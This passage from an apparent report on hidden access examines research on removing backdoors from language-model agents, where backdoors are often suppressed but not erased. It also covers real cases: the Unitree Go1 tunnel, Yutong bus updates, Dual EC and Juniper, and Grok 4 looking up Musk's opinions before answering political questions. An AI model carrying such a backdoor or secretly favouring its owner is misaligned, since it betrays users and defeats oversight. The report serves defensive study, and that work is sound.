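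The third stage removes most rerouting by training away the defender's action, but the model may still recognise the old trigger. Huang and colleagues examined one cleaned model with a tool that estimates which words each layer favours as the model's next word. The original backdoor had made the model transfer money when the user connected from certain internet addresses. The cleaned model did the user's task instead, but trigger-related words still ranked among the top ten candidates at some intermediate layers. This is only weak evidence of recognition, because before the cleaning such words were prominent even for harmless addresses.

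### Several backdoors in one model

An attacker might plant several backdoors in case the owner finds one. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four together, planting the defender's own backdoor erased only 28 of 78 (36%). Most of the additional survivors were rerouted or only partly preserved. Training the defender's backdoor away then removed the original backdoors in 19 of the 21 cases tested.

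The researchers also considered a defender who has discovered one of the original triggers. Training away that trigger's backdoor also removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors (87%). The exceptions were concentrated in a few models. In one, a backdoor that sent money in response to French requests still worked every time after the researchers had removed another that responded to internet addresses. An owner who finds and removes one backdoor has probably weakened any others, but should keep looking.

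### Why removal sometimes spreads

According to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), backdoors for the same task can cause very similar changes inside a model even when their triggers differ. Removing one backdoor may therefore disrupt the mechanism that another depends on.

Bouger and colleagues tested whether removing one backdoor also suppresses others in six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model had eight backdoors, which changed the output's language, mood or capitalization, or made the model write a fixed sentence. In an 8-billion-parameter model, removing the backdoor that switched to German, or either of the two that changed capitalization, also suppressed the one that switched to French. But the backdoors that produced "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE" survived almost every removal aimed at another backdoor. In general, removing one backdoor also suppressed another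 when it changed the model's activations in nearly the same way as removing the other directly.

All eight triggers consisted of three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore phrases of that kind. The fixed sentences survived, which is a bad sign for agents, because their payloads are often fixed commands. Huang and colleagues had more encouraging results, since their payloads were specific actions and most of them disappeared.

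*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) gives a clear counterexample in a model that finds documents for a search agent. The researchers adapted a method designed for image classifiers. They planted their own backdoor, which reached a 100% success rate, and then trained it away until that rate fell to zero, but the original backdoor survived. A real defender would have seen only that the planted backdoor was gone, and could easily have concluded that the method had worked.

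### Silencing and erasing

A backdoor is silenced if the trigger no longer produces the payload but the model keeps much of what it learned about the link between them. It is erased if the model is no closer to having the backdoor than a model that never had it. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by testing the real trigger, so they retrain the cleaned model on a few poisoned examples and see how quickly the backdoor returns.

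Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, did this with adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights. They removed the part of the adapter's output that changed most when the trigger appeared, which cut attack success from 60.4% to zero. Then they retrained on five poisoned examples, and after one pass attack success was above 90% for almost every existing method they tested. A clean model given the same examples was still at zero after one pass but reached 100% after two.

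The backdoor was therefore suppressed, not erased. If it had been erased, the attacker would have needed only one more pass through five examples to restore it, since anyone who can retrain the model can install a backdoor whether or not an old one remains. The difference matters more to an owner who keeps training the model on outside data, because a handful of leftover poisoned examples could accidentally revive a suppressed backdoor. Fu and Gao's own method is harder to undo. It replaces the deleted part of the adapter with directions taken from harmless training, and attack success was still zero after one pass and about 43% after two.

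Other kinds of model show the same pattern. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high attack success rate in models cleaned by pruning, which deletes suspicious parts of the network. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that most of the methods it tested on image models gave only superficial protection. Huang and colleagues call a backdoor "erased" based on how the agent behaves when it sees the trigger, so some of these backdoors may still be present but inactive.

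### What a defender must know, and what the model loses

A defender who knows the trigger can target the backdoor much more precisely. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, run a model on prompts with and without the trigger and take the difference between its average activations in the two cases. This difference gives a direction associated with the backdoor. Their method, NEEDLE, then edits the weights so that the middle and later layers can no longer move the activations along that direction.

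This direction overlaps with the ones that make a model refuse harmful requests. In one test, simply deleting it raised the share of harmful requests the model answered by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore holds four refusal directions nearly fixed while it makes the edit, which reduced the rise to about 6 points. Kim and colleagues compared it with four other methods on six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma and Qwen:

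| Method | Must the defender know the trigger? | Attack success left (Gemma / Qwen) | Ordinary ability lost (Gemma / Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69% / 65% | None |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples with the trigger added | Yes | 29% / 30% | None |
| CROW, which fine-tunes the model to keep successive layers' activations similar | No | 5% / 63% | 14.8% / 4.5% |
| BD-VAX, which uses deliberately backdoored copies to locate suspicious parts | No | 38% / 28% | None |
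| NEEDLE | Yes | 2% / 5% | 0.5% / 0.7% |

The second row combines very different results. Fine-tuning with the known trigger almost completely removed the four backdoors that produced an insult or a refusal, but the two that inserted a secret key into code still worked at least 84% of the time. The training prompts were general questions, so the models had probably learned to ignore the trigger in conversation but not in programming. An owner who knows the trigger should therefore train against it on the kind of task where the payload appears. For the two coding backdoors, the researchers used coding prompts with NEEDLE, which removed both completely.

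In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) report similarly low attack success without knowing the trigger or the payload. They train the suspect model on harmless science questions and then make it unlearn them. In three models, attack success fell from between 93% and 99% to about 1%. The models' perplexity on simple stories, which measures how badly they predict ordinary text, rose by between 11% and 25%. It is surprising that unlearning science questions removes a backdoor so thoroughly, and the result needs repeating. The paper also gives different sizes for two of the models in its text and its tables. Its payloads were false or hateful statements, not actions by an agent.

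A defender might also obtain the trigger by catching it in use. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies models that fill in many words at once instead of writing from left to right. Its detector looks for a word that strongly affects the answer but fits poorly with the rest of the prompt. It caught 99.3% of triggered prompts with a false positive rate of 5%. Training the model to give the same answer with and without the suspect word then cut attack success from 95% to 1%, with little change in the average quality of its ordinary answers. This defense works only if the key holder sends the trigger while the detector is running, and the detector relies on abilities that ordinary language models lack.

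Measurements of lost ability also need a comparison with models that have no backdoor. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) applied eight removal methods to image classifiers trained on data with essentially no poison. Seven of the methods lowered accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth usually ruined the model. Some of the loss that researchers attribute to removing a backdoor would therefore occur even if there were no backdoor to remove.

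### Beyond small models and planted backdoors

Huang and colleagues tested only one 8-billion-parameter model on one set of simulated tasks. Results from the model sizes tested so far show no clear trend to extend to larger models. In experiments by Zhan and colleagues, for example, clean fine-tuning left the most backdoor behavior in the middle-sized model.

The backdoors used may be a bigger limitation. Researchers planted nearly all of them by fine-tuning, with a definite trigger and a payload that a program could recognise. Few researchers designed them to withstand the removal method being tested. An attacker who has read these papers could train against the published methods, as Khilar did with a detector. None of the experiments tried to remove a secret loyalty where the model itself chooses when and how to act on it. Even if the average success rate holds for real agents, an owner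 with one model can't tell whether it is like the 56 models that lost their backdoor or the 15 that kept it.

### Replacing the model

An owner who has a trustworthy earlier version can avoid the problem by going back to it, even without knowing the trigger. This is easiest with an adapter, which leaves the original model's weights intact. As Fu and Gao point out, deleting everything the adapter adds restores the original model exactly. The owner also loses the adapter's useful training and has to repeat it on trusted data. A company that downloaded somebody's fine-tuned model can do much the same by returning to the original developer's release.

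Removing a backdoor costs much more when the poison is in the developer's own pretraining data. The developer has to find and delete the poisoned documents, return to a copy of the model saved before it was trained on them, and train again from there. If the documents were spread through the whole training set, no such copy exists and the developer has to start from scratch.

Training a replacement model on the same poisoned dataset would bring the backdoor back, and training it on the old model's output might too. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by Boisvert and colleagues in which a model learned to leak data by training on examples that another model had produced in a poisoned environment. Switching to a different developer's model helps less if both developers collected the same poisoned web pages.

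Removal is the better choice when the owner knows the trigger, can test the repair on the tasks where the payload occurs, and has no clean version to return to. Removal can also reduce the danger while a replacement is being trained, as long as something still checks the agent's tool calls. Replacement is better when the trigger is unknown and the agent controls money, credentials or dangerous equipment. The hospital whose purchasing agent secretly favours a supplier has no fixed trigger to train against, so it should restore a version from before the engineer had access. It should also keep an isolated copy of the compromised agent, which investigators could use to work out which past purchases to re-examine.

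## Hidden access found in real products and standards

Unlike a researcher who has planted a backdoor, the owner of a real product has to start from a clue, such as an unfamiliar program, a strange answer or an unexplained number in a technical standard. The evidence for what news reports tend to call backdoors varies a great deal. In the strongest cases, somebody has taken control of a device through the hidden access and shown how. In others, engineers have found a route that a manufacturer could use but no sign that it has. Sometimes there is only suspicion, because a system behaved oddly or because an organisation with a motive chose part of its design.

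### A remote-access service in a robot dog

The Chinese company Unitree marketed its Go1, a four-legged robot, as a companion for consumers. In March 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that it contained a remote-access service that its documentation didn't mention. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a notice that the Austin Hackers Association issued on the researchers' behalf, explains how the service works:

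1. When the robot starts up, a small computer inside it launches a program belonging to CloudSail, a commercial service for controlling equipment at a distance.
2. The program opens a tunnel to the outside. CloudSail can connect two machines even when the routers between them would normally block the connection.
3. Anyone with a valid API key, which is a password that one program presents to another, can come through the tunnel and take complete control of the robot.

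According to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*, the service activates once the robot detects an internet connection, and a key holder can also look through the robot's cameras. AHA! notes that an intruder could move from the robot to other devices on the owner's network. The robot's own login was easy to get past, since the default user name was "pi" and the password "123". Some of the robot's scripts depend on that login, so it is arguably a second backdoor, according to the notice.

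The researchers published a video confirming that they could control the robot, and a member of the association repeated the demonstration at a meeting. Misuse has not been confirmed. OpenCVE's *Unitree Go1 Robot Dog Backdoor Control Channel* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists the technical impact as total but the known exploitation only as a proof of concept. The evidence also doesn't show why Unitree installed the service. A company might want such a tunnel to help customers with repairs, but the channel was hidden regardless of motive because Unitree neither told owners about it nor asked them to opt in.

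The same database entry lists the flaw's severity as 6.6 out of 10, or medium, which seems low for complete control of a machine that, according to AHA!, police and soldiers sometimes use. The score is lower partly because an attacker first needs a valid key. That makes sense for judging the danger from strangers, but the requirement doesn't stop the manufacturer or anyone who has stolen the key.

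Whether Unitree responded quickly depends on which warning is counted. A researcher told the company about a suspected backdoor in a public post on 2 December 2023. Makris and Finisterre published their findings on 21 March 2025 and emailed Unitree the next day, and the company cancelled the key on 23 March without announcing it. heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover* describes the company as reacting very late, more than a year after the first warning. In Unitree's defence, the researcher had not yet confirmed the suspicion at that point, but the company took only two days to cancel the key once the details were public.

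Cancelling the key left the tunnel program installed on every robot. AHA! warns that the channel will open again if Unitree issues another key. To close it properly, an owner has to log in to the robot's internal computer and disable the service, which owners who haven't heard about the problem won't do.

### Vehicles that their makers can update

Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding region, tested what the makers of its electric buses could do remotely. Its engineers took two buses inside a mountain, a new one from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL. The rock kept out external signals, so the testers could see what each bus sent and received (Fortune, 2025).

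Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Yutong bus could receive software updates through a Romanian SIM card, and that this connection reached the control system for the battery and power supply. Yutong could therefore, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras on the buses had no internet connection, so no one abroad could watch the passengers through them. The VDL bus couldn't receive updates over the air. ScandAsia's *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses* adds that changing the VDL bus's software requires a physical connection, and that Yutong had access to the power systems for legitimate maintenance.

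Ruter found that this was technically possible but did not report that anyone had ever stopped a bus this way. Remote updating is also an ordinary feature of modern vehicles, unlike an undisclosed tunnel. The operator lacked an independent account of how far the connection reached.

Yutong disputes the finding. In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, that they affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not the control of the vehicle, and that remote control is technically impossible. Part of this is compatible with Ruter's test, because Yutong may well have sent only harmless updates over a connection that could carry harmful ones. The claim that remote control is impossible is harder to reconcile with a connection that reaches the power supply. Requiring the operator's approval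 for each update protects the operator only if something outside the manufacturer's control enforces the requirement.

Ruter also reports that experts found vulnerabilities in a Chinese software-update platform whose clients include Yutong. The provider has fixed them. An outsider who broke into such a platform might be able to reach vehicles from several manufacturers without the manufacturers' help.

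Ruter can protect its buses without waiting for Yutong. Each bus has a single connection between its critical systems and the outside world, so engineers can disconnect it or put a firewall on it. They can also delay updates to inspect them before they reach the bus. Ruter expects protecting buses to become harder as manufacturers integrate vehicle systems more closely and add driver assistance and autonomy. It compares today's buses to a car from 2016 and wants to set its requirements before the next generation arrives.

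Other buyers have since looked into the same risk. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026) reports that the Danish operator Movia published an assessment by the consultancy EY in September 2026. EY found no documented reason to regard Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk than others, and scored Yutong at 100% for documented alignment in software updates. But unlike Ruter, which tested a bus, EY worked only from questionnaires and documents, so its review is evidence about Yutong's stated procedures rather than what its buses can do. Singapore's transport ministry also relied on manufacturers' assurances when it stated in January 2026 that its existing electric buses lacked remote-command capabilities, although it had arranged independent technical assessments as well.

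Movia's figures suggest why operators don't simply buy elsewhere. It estimated in 2025 that choosing European electric buses over Chinese ones in future tenders would cost an extra 13 to 26 million kroner a year. Movia plans instead to ask for clearer contract terms on remote access and updates. The Norwegian transport ministry has proposed guidance for buyers but no ban. (What the law requires of manufacturers is a separate matter.)

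In a 2026 demonstration in Australia, the television programme *Four Corners* showed researchers interfering with a BYD Shark 6, a Chinese pickup truck. *BYD Shark 6* (2026), by Fortify Labs, the company that did the work, explains that the task was to simulate a manufacturer's access to a connected vehicle and show how someone could abuse it. The researchers owned the truck and assumed the manufacturer's access, so they did not investigate breaking in from outside. BYD objected that the supposed hacker had tapped into the truck's wiring, according to Carscoops' *BYD Says ‘Hacker’ Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring* (2026). Whether or not that is true, the demonstration was about what someone with control could do. It is not proof of a hidden channel, nor is it evidence that BYD has ever taken over a customer's truck or that a stranger could do so.

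### A chatbot that looked up its owner's opinions

Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions. Engineers can trace a connection in a bus to the part it controls, but this case offers no such definite link. The programmer Willison (2025) reports in *Grok* that he reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked which side the model supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. The model's displayed reasoning included the point that Musk's stance could provide context, given his influence. The model then searched the social network X for Musk's posts about the conflict and answered "Israel".

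Journalists at the news agency AFP found a case in which Grok went further and used Musk's opinions as a standard for judging a politician. eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* reports that Grok compared the candidates for mayor of New York and warned that one candidate's proposals could conflict with "Elon's vision". But in most of AFP's tests, Grok didn't cite Musk at all.

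Willison suggested that Grok had inferred that Musk's opinions were the nearest thing to its own, since it was built by xAI and Musk owned xAI. He doubted the more obvious explanation, an instruction in the system prompt, because Grok readily repeated the prompt when he asked for it and the text didn't mention Musk. For controversial questions, the prompt included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides.

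Two details support this explanation. When he asked Grok whom "one" should support, instead of whom it supported, it ran a broader search and wrote a long comparison of both sides. When another user asked the original question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". A model trained to promote Musk's views would be unlikely to drop them because of a change of pronoun, or to answer with the opposite side, but a model searching for an opinion to present as its own might do both.

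xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July 2025. It added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports this change to the system prompt. Such an instruction leaves the weights as they were, so whatever inclined the model to consult Musk may still be there.

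The case doesn't by itself prove a secret loyalty. A secret loyalty has to be intentional, and nothing in the public record shows that this behavior was. Forethought uses Grok 4 only as an illustration, "whether deliberate or not". The model also displayed its searches to anyone who opened its reasoning, so the behavior was poorly hidden.

On the other hand, the evidence doesn't rule out a deliberate loyalty. Even with a clean system prompt, the developer could have rewarded loyalty in training. xAI's explanation is weak evidence because xAI would have had the most to hide. Grok's denial to AFP that it had instructions to consult Musk is weaker still, because a model may be unable to report what it learned in training. Outsiders also had little documentation to compare the behaviour with. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI was criticised for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report, and quotes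 Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, who listed the searches for Musk's views among the model's undocumented behaviours.

An auditor could test these explanations by telling the model that a different company, with a different well-known owner, had built it. This would distinguish them better than more questions about Israel. If the model then looked up the other owner, that would support Willison's explanation. If it still looked up Musk, a tendency specific to Musk would be more likely, although his prominence in the training data might also explain this. Training records would be better evidence than either result, but only xAI has them.

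### A random-number generator with a master key

The Go1's key could have leaked at any time, and nobody could have told from the tunnel who was using it. Some designers of hidden access have tried to avoid this problem by making a key that nobody else can find. The US National Security Agency (NSA) calls this kind of weakness NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". The best-known example is Dual EC, a random-number generator that NIST included in a standard in 2006.

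Computers need unpredictable numbers to make encryption keys. Dual EC produces them with two fixed points on an elliptic curve, called *P* and *Q*. Such points can be added together, and *sP* means *P* added to itself *s* times. Computing *sP* from *s* is easy, but working back from *sP* to *s* is infeasible. The generator keeps a secret number *s*, its state, and repeats two steps:

1. It computes *sP* and takes the first coordinate of the result as its new state *s*.
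2. It computes *sQ* with the new state, drops the top 16 bits of the first coordinate, and outputs the rest.

Someone who knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ* can take one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, which gives a short list of candidates for the point *sQ*. Multiplying the right candidate by *d* gives *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, and the first coordinate of *sP* is the generator's next state. They can identify the right candidate by checking against a little more output. From then on they can predict every number the generator produces, including those that will become encryption keys. There is no practical way to find *d* from *P* and *Q*.

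In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, showed that whoever chose the two points could know *d*, but they did not accuse anyone of knowing it. In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents that Edward Snowden had leaked, that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST then advised against using Dual EC and later dropped it from the standard. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual EC the default in one of RSA's products, though RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

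*Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) treats it as settled that the NSA inserted a backdoor. The mathematics proves that the design allows a master key. The claim that the NSA held the key is an inference from the leaked documents and the agency's part in the design, since it has never published *d*. The inference is strong, because it is hard to see why else anyone would want such a slow generator with two unexplained points.

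### How someone changed the lock at Juniper

In 2008 the American company Juniper Networks added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Many organisations used these firewalls to encrypt traffic between their offices. As precautions, Juniper replaced the standard's *Q* with a point of its own and passed the output through a second generator, which should have hidden the raw numbers from eavesdroppers.

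The second precaution failed because a programming error made the software skip the second generator. The same release lengthened a random value from 20 bytes to 32. Each firewall sends this value unencrypted at the start of a connection, and the longer version gave an eavesdropper enough raw output to recover the state. Both changes look like ordinary programming, and outsiders can't tell whether they were accidents.

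In 2012 an intruder who had gained access to Juniper's source code replaced Juniper's *Q*. An intruder can easily create a point with a known key by picking a secret number *e*, setting *Q* = *eP* and calculating *d* from *e*. The rest of the generator could stay the same, and the firewalls worked as well as before. But anyone who had the new *d* could record encrypted traffic sent over the internet and read it without access to the firewall. A later release contained a cruder addition, a fixed password that let anyone log in as an administrator. The password looked like debugging code, so a programmer skimming the file could easily have missed it.

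Juniper found the unauthorised code in an internal review and announced it in December 2015, more than three years after the first change. Its initial patch restored the old *Q*. After outside researchers explained how the parts worked together, Juniper promised in January 2016 to remove Dual EC altogether. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that a hacking group linked to China had made the changes.

Dual EC's key was as hard to find as its designers intended, and nothing suggests that the intruder ever found the NSA's *d* or one for Juniper's original point. The intruder only had to change one number in the source code to make a new key and lock out anyone who held an old one. A cryptographic key therefore protects a hidden channel only while nobody else can edit the product that contains it. An agent's owner has the same problem, since an attacker who can rewrite the model's weights or software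 could take over an existing backdoor without breaking its cryptography.

### Access built for the police

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires US telephone companies to be able to hand over a customer's communications when a court orders it. Because the law is public, anyone can find out that this capability exists, who may use it and on whose authority. The interception systems are therefore not fully hidden channels, although a customer under surveillance doesn't know about the particular wiretap.

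In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several American carriers, including AT&T, Verizon and Lumen, and might have had access for months to the systems that handle these court orders. In a joint statement in November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records from several companies, compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some of the information that police had requested under court orders.

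The statement confirms that outsiders obtained material connected with lawful interception, but not that they used the interception systems to start wiretaps. Much of what they took may have come from the carriers' other systems. The copied requests would still have been valuable, because a foreign intelligence service could learn from them which of its agents the FBI was watching.

At the end of December, AT&T said it no longer detected the hackers in its networks, and Verizon said it had contained the intrusion. By then, American officials had advised people to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which carriers can't read and so can't expose to an intruder. The law still requires carriers to keep the interception systems.

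In these cases, people other than the intended holder gained access, whether the access was secret or disclosed. Legal limits on who may use an interception system do not stop people who are willing to break the law. Disclosure did help the carriers know which systems to protect and investigators know where to look, whereas Juniper's customers did not know that their firewalls contained a generator whose master key someone could replace.

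### The elliptic-curve seeds

The NSA's record with Dual EC made people suspicious of other numbers it had supplied. In 2000 NIST adopted a digital signature standard that included a set of elliptic curves, now among the most widely used in cryptography. Each curve's equation contains a coefficient derived by running a number called a seed through a hash function, which irreversibly scrambles its input. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the NSA supplied the seeds without explanation.

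The hash function was meant to reassure people that nobody could start with a weak curve and work back to a seed that produced it. But the NSA could have tried seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. In the best available account, Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, reportedly made the seeds by hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". That makes them sound harmless, but the account remains unconfirmed because he forgot the exact words and nobody could reproduce the seeds.

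In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found the real method, which involved no joke. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, who had offered a reward for the answer, wrote his own program to check it. The method is simple:

1. Take the current time, in seconds since the start of 1970, and use it to start drand48, an ordinary random-number generator found on Unix computers.
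2. Draw 20 bytes and try them as a seed.
3. If the resulting curve fails the standard's tests, draw the next 20 bytes and try again.

For P-256, the best known of the curves, the timestamp was 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the seed was the 1,842nd the program tried. A 20-byte seed has 2¹⁶⁰ possible values, so a program could not regenerate the published seeds from a few timestamps in 1997 and 1998 by luck.

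The discovery limits how many curves the NSA could have chosen from. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. Valsorda generously supposes that the agency could have picked any of those seconds, and then any of the first 16 suitable curves it produced. That makes about a billion options, or 2³⁰. In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to aim for a rare class of weak curves. The discovery rules out their technique, which would have needed 2⁷⁰ options, about a trillion times as many.

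The NSA could still have planted a weakness if roughly one curve in a billion had it. But outside cryptographers would then have had to miss a fairly common defect during 25 years of study, and Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had already argued that this was implausible when the curves had been studied for 15 years. Valsorda found no good explanation for why the method produces about twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published, though he suggests that a bug may have rejected half of them. His allowance of 16 curves per timestamp already covers this gap.

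In both cases, the same agency supplied unexplained numbers for a public standard, so suspicion alone could not distinguish them. Researchers could describe exactly what a key to Dual EC would look like and what it would do, and leaked documents later showed who was responsible and why. Nobody has found an exploitable weakness in the curves, and most specialists have always trusted them.

Examining the curves more closely could never have cleared them completely, because outsiders couldn't have seen a weakness that only the NSA knew about. A record of how the curves were made settled the matter, but investigators had to reconstruct it 29 years later because the NSA hadn't kept or published one. The random-feature backdoor in neural networks raises the same problem, because it also depends on who chose the random numbers. A developer could remove much of the reason for suspicion, with almost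 no effort, by publishing the seed for a training run and showing that it had little freedom in choosing that seed.

### The cases nobody has found

| Case | Strength of the evidence | Who installed the access | How people found it | Who else could use it | What closed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 tunnel | Confirmed control, no known misuse | Unitree | Researchers examined the robot's software | Anyone with the key | Cancelling the key, and disabling the service on each robot |
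| Yutong updates | Technical possibility, which Yutong denies | Yutong, for maintenance | Ruter tested a bus in isolation | Perhaps someone who broke into an update platform | A firewall and delayed updates, which Ruter is introducing |
| Grok 4 and Musk's views | Confirmed behaviour, suspected loyalty | Nobody, according to xAI | Users read the model's displayed reasoning | No known key | A new instruction, with the weights unchanged |
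| Dual EC | Proven room for a key, strong inference about its holder | The NSA | Researchers analysed the mathematics, and documents leaked | Anyone who could change *Q* in a product | Withdrawal from the standard |
| Juniper's firewalls | Confirmed tampering | Juniper added Dual EC, and an intruder changed it | Juniper reviewed its own code | Anyone who learned the fixed password | Patches, then a promise to remove Dual EC |
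| US wiretap systems | Confirmed theft of related records | Carriers, as the law requires | Investigators traced an intrusion | The hackers | Removing the hackers, while the systems remain |
| Elliptic-curve seeds | Suspicion, now much less plausible | No known backdoor | Claude reconstructed how the NSA made the seeds | Nobody known | Nothing to close |

The number of known cases doesn't show whether hidden channels are rare or common, because it leaves out every channel that nobody has found. Suppose three channels of some kind have come to light. If investigators find half of all such channels, about six exist. If they find one in a thousand, about 3,000 exist. Nobody knows which share is closer to the truth. It would help to know how many products have been searched properly without anything being found, but researchers seldom publish those results.

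Undiscovered cases are also unlikely to resemble the known ones, which probably over-represent careless installers, explicit code and equipment that people can take apart. Makris and Finisterre could log in to the robot, Ruter could test a bus inside a mountain, and Juniper could read its own source code. A customer who reaches a language model only through its provider's servers cannot inspect it in a comparable way. Grok 4's searches came to light because the model displayed them, and a model that favoured its owner without searching would have been much harder to notice. A channel in daily use also leaves more traces than one kept for a single occasion.

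None of these cases involves a confirmed backdoor in a language model's weights, like the ones researchers have planted in supply-chain experiments. That is only weak evidence that such backdoors are uncommon, since detection methods are new and few people have applied them to commercial models. To estimate the rate, investigators would have to choose products at random, rather than start with suspicious ones, and examine each with the same access as its manufacturer. Even then, the estimate would be only a minimum, because they would miss any channel they didn't know how to recognise.

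## Regaining control when no failsafe was built

In most of the known cases, somebody could still close the channel. Unitree cancelled its key, Juniper patched its firewalls, and Ruter's engineers can disconnect a bus from the outside world. If nobody built a failsafe, owners have to improvise, and their options depend on who, if anyone, still holds the key to the channel.

### Who holds the key

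Suppose the care robot stops obeying the elderly woman. An outsider may have stolen the manufacturer's login or learned a trigger. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* that computer scientists planted a backdoor in an AI model, which a single code word activates. Here the woman and the manufacturer want the same thing, and the manufacturer can help because it has the source code and can send updates.

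The manufacturer could also use the channel against her, for example by disabling the robot during a dispute over a bill. Because the manufacturer also controls the reset procedure, support line and update service, she needs a way in that doesn't depend on it. Some owners of robot vacuum cleaners arrange this in advance with software that replaces the manufacturer's cloud service and keeps the robot on the home network. According to Valetudo's *Cloud replacement for vacuum robots enabling local-only operation*, obstacle avoidance still works offline because it runs in the robot's firmware. Some of the manufacturer's code therefore stays on the robot, so the software can block access that depends on the cloud but can't stop a payload that is already installed.

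The password to a robot's hidden control channel may also be lost. If the only engineer who knows it dies, nobody is sending the robot hostile orders, but nobody can correct it either, and it keeps following its last orders. Someone trying to regain control can't be sure that nobody has the missing password, so it is safer to treat it as stolen.

Finally, the manufacturer may have shut down, leaving owners without its servers, its update service or the people who understood the robot. This has already happened to thousands of families.

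### Moxie

The American company Embodied released Moxie, a $799 robot for children aged 5 to 10, in 2020. Many of the children who used it were autistic. An early profile, IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning*, reported that 90% of Moxie's processing took place on the robot itself. But as Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* explains, its conversations came from a language model that needed a constant connection to the cloud. The 90% figure was therefore a poor guide to how much the robot could do alone.

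In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing after what the news site Aftermath calls a sudden withdrawal of funding. Rowlands (2026), in *What Happens When a Kid’s Robot Best Friend Dies?*, quotes a report that the robots depended on outside servers the company could no longer pay for.

Embodied then proposed OpenMoxie, a program that owners could run on a home computer in place of the company's servers. A robot first needed an update that would let it connect to the program. AppleInsider's *Moxie robot may be saved by a last-minute open-sourcing effort* reports that the update took at least an hour to install and was available only while Embodied's servers were running. The company promised no support and gave no release date for the program. According to Aaron's *What Happens When Robots Die?*, the program was eventually released, but the servers had shut down on 30 January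 2025, and robots that hadn't received the update by then couldn't use it.

So Embodied rescued the robots through its own remote-control channel, with an update that changed which computer each robot took instructions from. An attacker would want to make the same change. An owner who had blocked all updates for safety would have lost the use of the robot.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, criticise OpenMoxie for its late notice, technical difficulty and lack of support, and call it damage control. They showed 72 American adults a four-minute video of distressed children and asked who was responsible and whether the service should continue. Participants were almost evenly divided on continuing it. Their most common suggestion for making such robots last was to let them work offline. A small group that has just watched crying children is a poor guide to what the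 public would pay for, but offline operation would also help in the other three situations.

Aaron recommends software escrow, in which a third party holds the source code, documentation and tools and releases them to customers if the maker fails. With escrow, owners would not have had to rush to install an update, but somebody would still have to pay to run the language model. If the robot accepts only updates that carry the maker's digital signature, the escrow company also needs the signing key, which makes it another key holder.

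A robot that keeps working after its maker closes may be more dangerous than one that stops, as Moxie did, because nobody repairs newly discovered flaws. If the robot trusts any server at a certain web address, a stranger could buy the address when its registration lapses and start sending the robot commands.

### Isolating the system and revoking its credentials

An owner who still has some access can try to recover the system in five steps: isolate it, revoke its credentials, stop it, restore a trusted version, and check that version. This order follows NIST's general advice to contain an incident before removing its cause and restoring service (*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management*, 2025). An owner may have to start without knowing what is wrong. In-Q-Tel (2026), a technology investor that works with US intelligence agencies, warns that finding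 the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, and advises owners to decide before deployment what to do with the system in the meantime.

Staff would isolate the hospital's purchasing agent by cutting its network connections and disabling its tools. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025), which lists backdoors among the incidents to prepare for, also advises copying the model's weights and other evidence before doing anything that might destroy them. NIST mentions that some organisations let an intruder continue in an isolated environment to observe the intruder's actions, but warns that the delay gives the intruder time to reach other systems.

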